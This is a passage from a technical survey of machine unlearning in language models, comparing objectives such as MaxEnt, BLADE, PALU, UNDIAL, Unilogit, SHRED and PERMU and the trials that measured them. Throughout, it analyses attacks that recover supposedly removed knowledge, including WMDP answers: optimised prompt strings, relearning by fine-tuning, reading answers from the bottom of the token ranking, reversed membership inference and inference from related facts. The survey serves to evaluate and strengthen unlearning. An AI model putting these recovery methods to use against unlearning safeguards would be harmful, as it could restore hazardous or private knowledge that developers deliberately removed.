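Their main finding concerns inferring a removed fact from related facts that the model still accepts. They tried to remove 200 facts from each of two models, then gave a language model all the related facts that the unlearned model still accepted and asked how strongly these implied the removed one. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one run of a method equivalent to GradDiff reduced the direct evidence for the facts by 15.4%, but only by 3.0% once the related facts were included. Other settings came closer to complete removal. The strongest GradDiff run reduced the direct evidence by 95.6%, and by 90.4% with related facts included, but the model then gave its original judgment on only 17.5% of neighbouring facts. An attacker can sometimes infer a fact from related ones even if the ranking of the answer reveals nothing.

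### The case that existing evaluations are inconclusive

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that many tests can't support the claim that unlearning has failed, partly because a test may put information into the model. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which predates TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictitious authors. The model's accuracy then improved on questions about other TOFU authors, whom it had never encountered. The questions must contain patterns that help with guessing, so a similar improvement after a relearning test need not mean that old knowledge has returned.

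Optimised prompts raise the same suspicion, because the prompt itself could store the answers. An earlier attack searched for a 100-token string to place before WMDP questions, and it raised an unlearned model's accuracy to almost 55%. Feng and colleagues estimate that storing that many correct answers takes about 1,430 bits, and that a string of this length can hold about 1,500. This capacity is weak evidence that the string did store the answers, because the attackers fitted it to fewer than ten questions. It could have picked up the other answers only through the original model, which also guided the search.

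To show that such a transfer is possible, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the test questions until it overfitted, then used that copy to optimise a string. The string raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. It may have carried answers or helped the model use knowledge it already had. A string optimised on a copy without the answers would have helped separate these effects.

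They also object that results depend on the task. With an optimised string in front of each question, an unlearned Zephyr model chose the correct letter 53.9% of the time but wrote out the correct answer only 26.3% of the time. Fine-tuning attacks also restored accuracy much more when it was measured by the choice of letter than by the relative probability of the written answers, particularly after NPO.

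One of their comparisons is almost a test of rank. For RMU and NPO, they searched for short additions to the prompt that would bring out the correct letter. They measured success in two ways, by whether the correct letter beat the other three letters and by whether it beat every token in the vocabulary. Unlearning reduced success only slightly by the first standard and much more by the second. Apparently the correct letter often lost first place in the vocabulary but stayed ahead of the other letters, which greedy decoding would miss. The optimised additions might have helped to create that order, so the comparison would be more convincing with ordinary prompts.

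The possibility that a test adds information matters most for relearning tests without a control model that never had the knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues used oracle models as this control. Deeb and Roger included a comparable control for the birthdays but could not do so for facts from pretraining. The Hindi filler text used by Jang, Hossain and colleagues was not optimised to bring out answers, so it could hardly have supplied them, and repeated sampling adds no information to the model.

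Task dependence is the more serious problem for the multiple-choice results. Jang, Hossain and colleagues measured only answer letters, and DF-MCQ trains on the same format that its best ranking test uses. Neither result shows where the words of an answer would rank. The truth ratio scores written answers, but only in one wording.

Both objections apply less to Hu and colleagues' recovery of postcodes from the bottom of the ranking. Their rule needs the format of a postcode and one further bit of information for the whole forget set, namely whether to read from the top or the bottom. This is too little information to supply five people's postcodes, and the same rule did not recover them from a model that had never been trained on them. The result covers only short answers in a known format, and Feng and colleagues would be right not to extend it to open-ended text.

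## Trials of objectives that choose where the correct token should end up

GradDiff doesn't specify where the correct token should end up, and MaxEnt aims to tie it with every other token, which training seldom achieves. Several newer objectives define an end point more carefully. REVS, which hides secrets between the two ends of the ranking, sets a target rank directly. The others set a target for logits, probabilities or entropy, but each target still implies a rank for the correct token.

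### Entropy losses that treat every token alike

The first trial of MaxEnt as a fine-tuning objective applied the loss to the question's tokens as well as the answer's. Yuan and colleagues measured forgetting as one minus the average of five scores: word overlap with the true answer, the true answer's probability, similarity in meaning to the old output, whether the output implies the true answer, and $1-\min(R, 1/R)$, where $R$ is the truth ratio. This last score penalises a model for avoiding the true answer as much as for favouring it, and it is close to its best value for any nearly flat distribution, whichever token is slightly more likely.

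On TOFU, models trained with MaxEnt forgot more than those trained with the other untargeted methods and kept their general ability stable, even when the researchers made them forget 90% of the dataset's authors over nine successive rounds. The researchers also made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 20 real people. "Neighbours" in this table are other real people the model should still remember.

| Method | Forgetting score | Ability on neighbours | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | GSM8K (arithmetic) |
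|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.30 | 0.61 | 51.1% | 75.5% |
| GradDiff | 0.90 | 0.24 | 7.4% | 27.1% |
| Negative preference optimization with a retain term | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| MaxEnt | 0.93 | 0.49 | 48.5% | 69.5% |

The researchers did not measure rank, but the forgetting score limits how much of the original ranking can have survived. A score of 0.93 means that the five components add up to at most 0.35, so word overlap with the true answers was at most 35%. If the evaluation used greedy decoding and the correct token had stayed first at every position, the overlap would have been near 100%. The correct token could still have ranked first at many positions, because one wrong token near the start can change the rest of the output.

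*BLADE* uses the same entropy loss with a cap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\; \tau \log K - H(P_t)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $\tau$ is the share of the maximum entropy at which training stops for a token. Below this cap, the gradient is the same as in MaxEnt, so the loss treats all candidate tokens alike and free logits keep their old order. The correct token also keeps a larger lead than under MaxEnt, because training stops sooner. Before each forgetting step, BLADE trains on the retain set to repair damage, and a penalty grows whenever the loss on that set exceeds a budget.

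In the trial with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 20 forgotten TOFU authors, general ability was 0.593, against 0.591 for a retrained model. The outputs shared only 3.9% of their wording with the true answers, compared with 37.9% for the retrained model, so the old token ranking evidently did not survive throughout the answers. The gap also makes it unlikely that the retain set supplied the new top tokens, a possibility the earlier derivation allowed, because the outputs would then have looked more like the retrained model's.

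The cap seems to have helped. On the Harry Potter books from MUSE, removing it lowered the score for retained knowledge from 0.658 to 0.604 and raised the score for knowledge the model was meant to forget from 0.110 to 0.161, though each figure comes from a single run. On the news articles, the score for retained knowledge was 0.490, compared with 0.552 for a retrained model, and much of the knowledge the model was meant to forget remained (0.545, compared with 0.324 for the retrained model).

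### Flattening from the top down

*Constrained Entropic Unlearning* replaces entropy with the gap between the highest logit and the average logit:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \Big(\max_k z_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k\Big)^2$$

The paper calls this logit-margin flattening. The loss is zero only when all logits are equal. Although it treats all tokens alike, it need not preserve their old order as MaxEnt does, because the proof of order preservation requires a smooth loss and this one has a kink wherever two tokens tie for first place. If $m$ is the gap, a step of size $\eta$ lowers the top logit by $2\eta m(1-1/K)$ and raises each of the others by $2\eta m/K$. The top token is therefore the only one to fall until it passes the runner-up, which then falls instead.

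In the four-token example with logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0 and a step size of 0.1, "Historical" loses first place to "Romance" at the seventh step, regains it at the eighth and loses it again at the ninth, so which of them finishes first depends on when training stops. On free logits, this loss erases the original order at the top of the ranking, which MaxEnt would preserve.

The loss also avoids much of the slowdown near the uniform distribution. With a vocabulary of 50,000, when a token has twice its uniform probability, the gradient on its logit is about 1.4, compared with 0.00002 or 0.00003 for the two entropy losses. The gradient still shrinks to zero as the gap closes, but it isn't scaled down by a factor of $1/K$.

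Instead of adding a retain term with a fixed weight, the method minimises the forget loss under a constraint:

$$L(D_R,\theta) \le (1+\alpha)\,L(D_R,\theta_0)$$

where $\theta_0$ are the original weights and $\alpha$ sets how much damage is acceptable. A multiplier raises the weight of the retain loss whenever the model exceeds the limit and lowers it again afterwards.

In the trial on Llama-3.1-8B with 20 forgotten authors, the method scored 0.725 for general ability, compared with 0.649 for a retrained model. It scored 0.960 for forgetting, which is measured by a harmonic mean combining the answer's probability, word overlap and truth ratio. Since no component can exceed 1, word overlap must have been at most 11%. GradDiff scored zero for forgetting because its truth ratio was essentially zero. Under TOFU's definition, this would mean that the true answer was still far more probable than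 the false ones. If the evaluation used the smaller of the ratio and its inverse, as some do, the true answer could equally have been far less probable. The score therefore can't show whether GradDiff had left the answers at the top or bottom of the ranking.

Unlearning mainly harmed the quality of the text. A language model acting as judge gave the outputs 7.7 out of 10 for fluency, compared with 9.8 for the retrained model, because the unlearned model no longer wrote coherent answers about the forgotten authors. On MUSE's news articles, the word-overlap score for retained knowledge fell from 0.555 to 0.397 with Llama-2-7B, but rose slightly with the 13-billion-parameter version. In the trial of BLADE, logit-margin flattening did better than BLADE on these articles at first, but the model collapsed when the forget set was four times larger or after a second removal.

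### Flattening only the likely tokens

Zhai and colleagues argue that a small number of likely tokens determines what a model outputs, so there is little point in changing the rest. Their method, Prefix-Aware Localized Unlearning (PALU), takes the set $T$ of the $n$ tokens that the original model ranked highest and pulls their logits towards a common value $c$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in T}(z_i - c)^2$$

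They settled on $n = 5000$ and set $c$ to the average of all the model's current logits. If $c$ stays fixed during a step, the step multiplies every distance $z_i - c$ by the same factor, $1-2\eta/n$. On free logits, a step of any ordinary size therefore preserves the order within the set, much as DF-MCQ preserves the order within the answer letters it flattens.

PALU does not pull the tokens outside the set in this way, so its target rank for the correct token is unusual. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. If about half of the 27,000 tokens outside the set have logits above the average, those 13,500 all rank above the 5,000 flattened tokens. The correct token would then rank near the middle of the vocabulary, but still slightly ahead of the other plausible answers. Someone with a second model could use that model's top tokens to identify most of the set, then pick the member that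 ranks highest in the unlearned model.

PALU applies this loss only to the first three tokens of each sensitive phrase, and keeps the model's predictions for ordinary words close to the original ones. Zhai and colleagues found that extending the loss beyond three tokens brought almost no further gain, because a different opening leads to a different answer. But because the loss skips the later tokens, they may still rank first after the original opening, so someone who knows or guesses the start of a name could recover the rest.

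The trial used PALU to make two models forget ten TOFU authors. Afterwards, the true next token ranked first at 59% of positions for Llama-2-7B and 65% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 67% and 62% for the retrained models. General ability scores were within 0.02 of the retrained models' scores. Forget quality was 0.71 for Llama-2-7B and 0.92 for Llama-3.1-8B, while negative preference optimization scored 0.63 on both. These scores are p-values, so the higher ones don't show that PALU came closer to a retrained model.

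The same trial helps explain how word overlap can be low while part of the old ranking survives. After logit-margin flattening, Llama-2-7B still ranked the true next token first at 65% of positions. In this test the model is given the true preceding words at every position, whereas in a word-overlap test it has to generate them itself. The two trials used different settings, so the comparison is only suggestive.

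Zhai and colleagues also ran a membership inference test based on loss. For Llama-3.1-8B, the test scored 0.143 on PALU's model and 0.362 on the retrained one. They interpret the lower score as better privacy, but an attacker can reverse the test and look for texts with abnormally high loss. The reversed test would correctly distinguish forgotten from unseen texts in 86% of pairs for PALU's model, compared with 64% for the retrained model. *BLADE* makes the same mistake when it takes consistently positive privacy-leakage scores, which indicate abnormally high loss, as a sign that nothing leaks.

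### Lowering only the correct token

Three other methods leave the wrong tokens as they are and set a target for the correct one. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *UNDIAL*, subtract a constant $\gamma$ from its logit in the original model, then train the model to match the resulting distribution:

$$\tilde z_y = z_y - \gamma, \qquad \tilde z_j = z_j \quad (j \ne y)$$

The aim is for the model to output its second choice instead of the correct token. Because the target stays fixed, training has an end point, which gradient ascent lacks.

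Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025), in *Unilogit*, remove the need to choose $\gamma$. They set the correct token's logit so that its probability becomes exactly $1/K$:

$$\tilde z_y = \log\Big(\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne y} e^{z_j}\Big)$$

They chose this value because it represents complete uncertainty about the token. They recompute the target from the current model at every step because they assume the model is moving closer to a retrained one.

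*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to give the correct token zero probability, but only at the half of the positions in each answer or passage where the original model gave that token the lowest probability. These tend to be names, dates and other specifics. At the remaining positions, it trains the model to match its original distribution, which takes the place of a retain set.

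To see what ranks these targets imply, suppose a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives "Historical" a probability of 0.9. Ten other genres share 0.08, 90 other sensible words share 0.015, 900 words that fit loosely share 0.004, and 48,999 junk tokens share the remaining 0.001. The probabilities within each group are equal.

| Target | Probability of "Historical" | Rank in the vocabulary | Rank among the 11 genres |
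|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| UNDIAL, $\gamma = 3$ | 0.31 | 1 | 1 |
| UNDIAL, $\gamma = 10$ | 0.0004 | 101 | 11 |
| Unilogit | 0.00002 | 1,001 | 11 |
| UNDIAL, $\gamma = 30$ | $8 \times 10^{-13}$ | 50,000 | 11 |
| SHRED | 0 | 50,000 | 11 |

Under Unilogit, "Historical" has the probability it would have in a uniform distribution, $1/K$, yet it outranks 98% of the vocabulary. The other $K-1$ tokens share the remaining $1-1/K$, so their average probability is also $1/K$. In a peaked distribution, a few tokens raise that average and nearly all the others are below it. Unless the other tokens all have equal probability, at least one is above the average and at least one is below it, so Unilogit's target never puts the correct token first or last in the vocabulary.

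In the last column, which considers only genres, the correct answer is at the bottom under every target except the weakest, so a reader can again find it by picking the worst-ranked token. Training on random incorrect answers has the same weakness here, and so would a target rank of 500 to 1,000, like the one REVS used. An oracle model might rank "Historical" anywhere among the genres, which no fixed probability or rank can imitate.

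Training may not reach these targets. For Unilogit on free logits, a short calculation shows that the gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

$$W = p_y \log\frac{(K-1)\,p_y}{1-p_y}$$

This weight is zero when $p_y = 1/K$ and negative below that value, so training raises the token's probability again if it falls too far. With small steps, the logits follow the path of gradient ascent until they reach the target. In the four-token example, "Historical" would stop between the fifth and sixth steps, in second place. The gaps between the wrong tokens widen during training, so fewer tokens would end up above the correct one than the table suggests. In a vocabulary of 50,000, the weight is only about 0.0005 when the token still has ten times its target probability, so a run could easily end there.

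### What the trials of these targets measured

Dong and colleagues tested UNDIAL on GPT-Neo 125M, a small model that had memorised passages from its training data. Their extraction score measures how many three-token sequences from a passage reappear in the model's continuation. Their text-quality score compares the model's writing with human text, and higher is better.

| Method and strength | Extraction score | Text quality |
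|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.202 | 0.718 |
| UNDIAL, $\gamma = 3$ | 0.111 | 0.674 |
| UNDIAL, $\gamma = 10$ | 0.019 | 0.450 |
| UNDIAL, $\gamma = 30$ | 0.013 | 0.437 |
| Negative preference optimization, weaker setting | 0.114 | 0.685 |
| Negative preference optimization, stronger setting | 0.038 | 0.026 |

The weakest UNDIAL setting left about half of the extraction score, as the derivation would predict for confident answers. Subtracting 3 from a logit lowers a probability of 0.999 only to 0.98, so the token still ranks first. The two strongest settings gave almost the same results, although their target odds differ by a factor of nearly 500 million. Once the correct token is very improbable, the gradient towards an even smaller target is negligible, so with $\gamma = 30$ the token may never have reached the bottom of the ranking. Dong and colleagues also define a test that measures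 how often the correct token ranks first, but neither this test nor the extraction score can detect a token at the bottom.

UNDIAL used no retain set, yet average accuracy on six language-understanding tests fell only from 50.3% to 49.8% at the strongest setting. The quality of the generated text did suffer. A version that changed only names and nouns gave a better balance between forgetting and text quality.

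Vasilev and colleagues came closest to comparing whole distributions with an oracle's. On 100 samples from the forgotten news articles in MUSE, they measured the divergence between each unlearned model's outputs and those of a retrained model. Unilogit's outputs were closer to the retrained model's than those of UNDIAL or negative preference optimization. This is better evidence than word overlap because divergence covers wrong tokens as well as the correct one. But likely tokens dominate an average divergence, so it can be almost the same whether an improbable answer ranks third or last among 11 genres.

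Unilogit was also tested on making a model forget the product listings of individual sellers on an e-commerce site. For the smallest seller, accuracy on MMLU was 60.2% after Unilogit, compared with 60.8% after two methods that hardly made the model forget anything. On a benchmark about famous people, where no retain set was available, plain gradient ascent did almost as well as Unilogit over the range tested. This may be because, according to the derivation, the two methods follow the same path until the correct token's probability gets close to $1/K$.

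The SHRED trial covered four benchmarks and measured the probability of the true answer, word overlap, general ability and membership leakage. In this table, "forgotten text" means overlap with the original continuation for the news articles and biographical facts, but a score for knowledge of the text for the books.

| Dataset | Forgotten text: SHRED | Forgotten text: retrained | Ability to keep: before | Ability to keep: SHRED |
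|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE news articles | 0.202 | 0.208 | 0.552 | 0.389 |
| MUSE Harry Potter books | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.669 | 0.519 |
| Hubble biographical facts | 0.113 | 0.119 | 0.501 | 0.512 |

SHRED came close to the retrained models on forgetting, but it damaged knowledge of related news and books. On TOFU, the average probability of correct answers about the retained authors fell from 0.99 to 0.74. The privacy-leakage scores were between −12 and −39 on a scale of −100 to 100, so by this measure the forgotten texts looked slightly too familiar. This is evidence that the model does not strongly avoid whole texts, despite the target of zero. The scores reveal little about the selected tokens, because half of each text keeps its original predictions.

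One sample answer shows why the selection of positions matters. The fictitious author Rajeev Majumdar was born on June 9, 1951. After SHRED, the model answered March 25, 1951, which the paper counts as forgotten even though the year is correct. The retrained model answered August 12, 1971. The year may have been among the positions that SHRED did not target.

The loss printed in *SHRED* can't be exactly what the researchers used. It compares the two distributions only over the top tokens that remain after removing the correct one, so the model would match the target perfectly before training began. The code presumably keeps the correct token in the comparison, but how it does so would affect that token's final rank.

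In a relearning test, Hu, Rostami and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model on 40 of the 400 forgotten TOFU answers. The average probability of the forgotten answers rose by 0.15 in the model unlearned with SHRED, by 0.47 in the model unlearned with negative preference optimization, and by 0.05 in a model originally trained without them.

### Lowering related tokens together

Pushing down only "Historical" may leave "Period" as the new first choice. For such cases, SHRED has a variant that also sets to zero the smallest group of top tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. But if the correct token alone holds more than 90%, the group contains only that token, and the synonyms keep their places in the ranking. The variant therefore helps least with the answers the model has memorised best.

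*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) addresses synonyms with a method called PERMU. It adds random noise to the model's internal representation of the words on which the answer most depends, such as a person's name. The disturbed model can still use the grammar and the rest of the question, but not the link between the name and the fact. Tokens that become less probable under the noise are likely to be related to the answer, so PERMU doesn't need a list of synonyms. It subtracts the original distribution from the disturbed one and trains the model towards the difference.

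The disturbed distribution alone would imitate an oracle model reasonably well, since it reflects what the question implies without the name. Subtracting the original distribution from it, however, can push the correct answer to the bottom of the ranking. Suppose the disturbed model gives the five genres in the earlier vocabulary the same probabilities as the oracle model. "Historical" then falls from 0.826 to 0.25 after the noise, a difference of −0.576, while "Romance" rises from 0.112 to 0.40, a difference of +0.288. The other three genres also have positive differences, so "Historical" comes last if the target keeps the order of these differences. A synonym that the original model considered likely would be low too, so a reader might find a cluster of related words at the bottom instead of one answer.

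Wang and colleagues tested PERMU on models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. They used the original questions, paraphrases, versions with other names for the same person, reversed questions and questions that needed one further step of reasoning. They report improvements of up to 50.40% in forgetting the original data and up to 40.73% in forgetting the related knowledge, while general ability remained high. Across the methods they compared, many unlearned models could still produce paraphrased answers, and the facts often remained in the middle layers.

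Their scores use word overlap, probability and the truth ratio, not rank. One score divides general ability by the average of word overlap and probability on the forget set, so it rewards pushing those two values far below a retrained model's. With the figures for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct in *BLADE*, the retrained model would score 2.4 and BLADE about 25.

### The target ranks compared

The next table shows where the correct token, starting in first place, would end up if each objective reached its goal on free logits (or, for the flattening losses, nearly reached it). The last column gives the measure from each trial that comes closest to testing rank.

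| Objective | Rank in the vocabulary | Rank among plausible answers | Closest measure in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt | First, by a small lead | First | Word overlap |
| BLADE | First, by a larger lead | First | Word overlap |
| Logit-margin flattening | Near first, depending on the last step | Near first | Word overlap |
| PALU | Near the middle | First, by a small lead | How often the correct token ranks first |
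| UNDIAL | Anywhere, depending on $\gamma$ | First to last | Overlap of three-token sequences |
| Unilogit | Neither first nor last | Usually last | Divergence from a retrained model |
| SHRED | Last | Last | Word overlap |
| PERMU | At or near the bottom | Last, or among synonyms near the bottom | Word overlap and truth ratio |

None of these trials counted how often the correct token ranked last or tried to recover answers from the bottom of the ranking. The restricted search that recovered the Canadian postcodes would directly test UNDIAL, Unilogit, SHRED and PERMU. The equivalent test for the flattening methods is to supply the correct preceding words and take the highest-ranked plausible answer.

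### When users see only sampled text

Defenders of flattening can reply that a small surviving preference hardly matters if users see only sampled text. The best support for this is a bound in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*. If the highest logit exceeds the average by at most $\delta$, then

$$\max_k p_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+(K-1)\,e^{-\delta K/(K-1)}} \;\approx\; \frac{1+\delta}{K}$$

With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a gap of 0.1, even the top token appears only about once in 116,000 samples. An observer would need about 50 million samples to establish that one particular token was 10% more probable than an equal share, and more to find that token without knowing which one to test. Sampling cannot realistically recover an answer of several tokens. The same reasoning applies to a correct token that Unilogit has lowered to $1/K$.

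The reply depends on how flat the distribution is and on the sampling settings. BLADE's cap allows a token to keep a substantial probability, in which case ordinary sampling would find it quickly. If the software draws only from the 50 most probable tokens, as some programs do by default, a correct token ranked first in an almost flat distribution appears about once in 50 attempts. That is frequent enough to expose a one-word answer to someone who can check guesses.

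The reply also does not help once the weights are public. Even sampled text can reveal which author the developer removed, if the model answers fluently about all the others.
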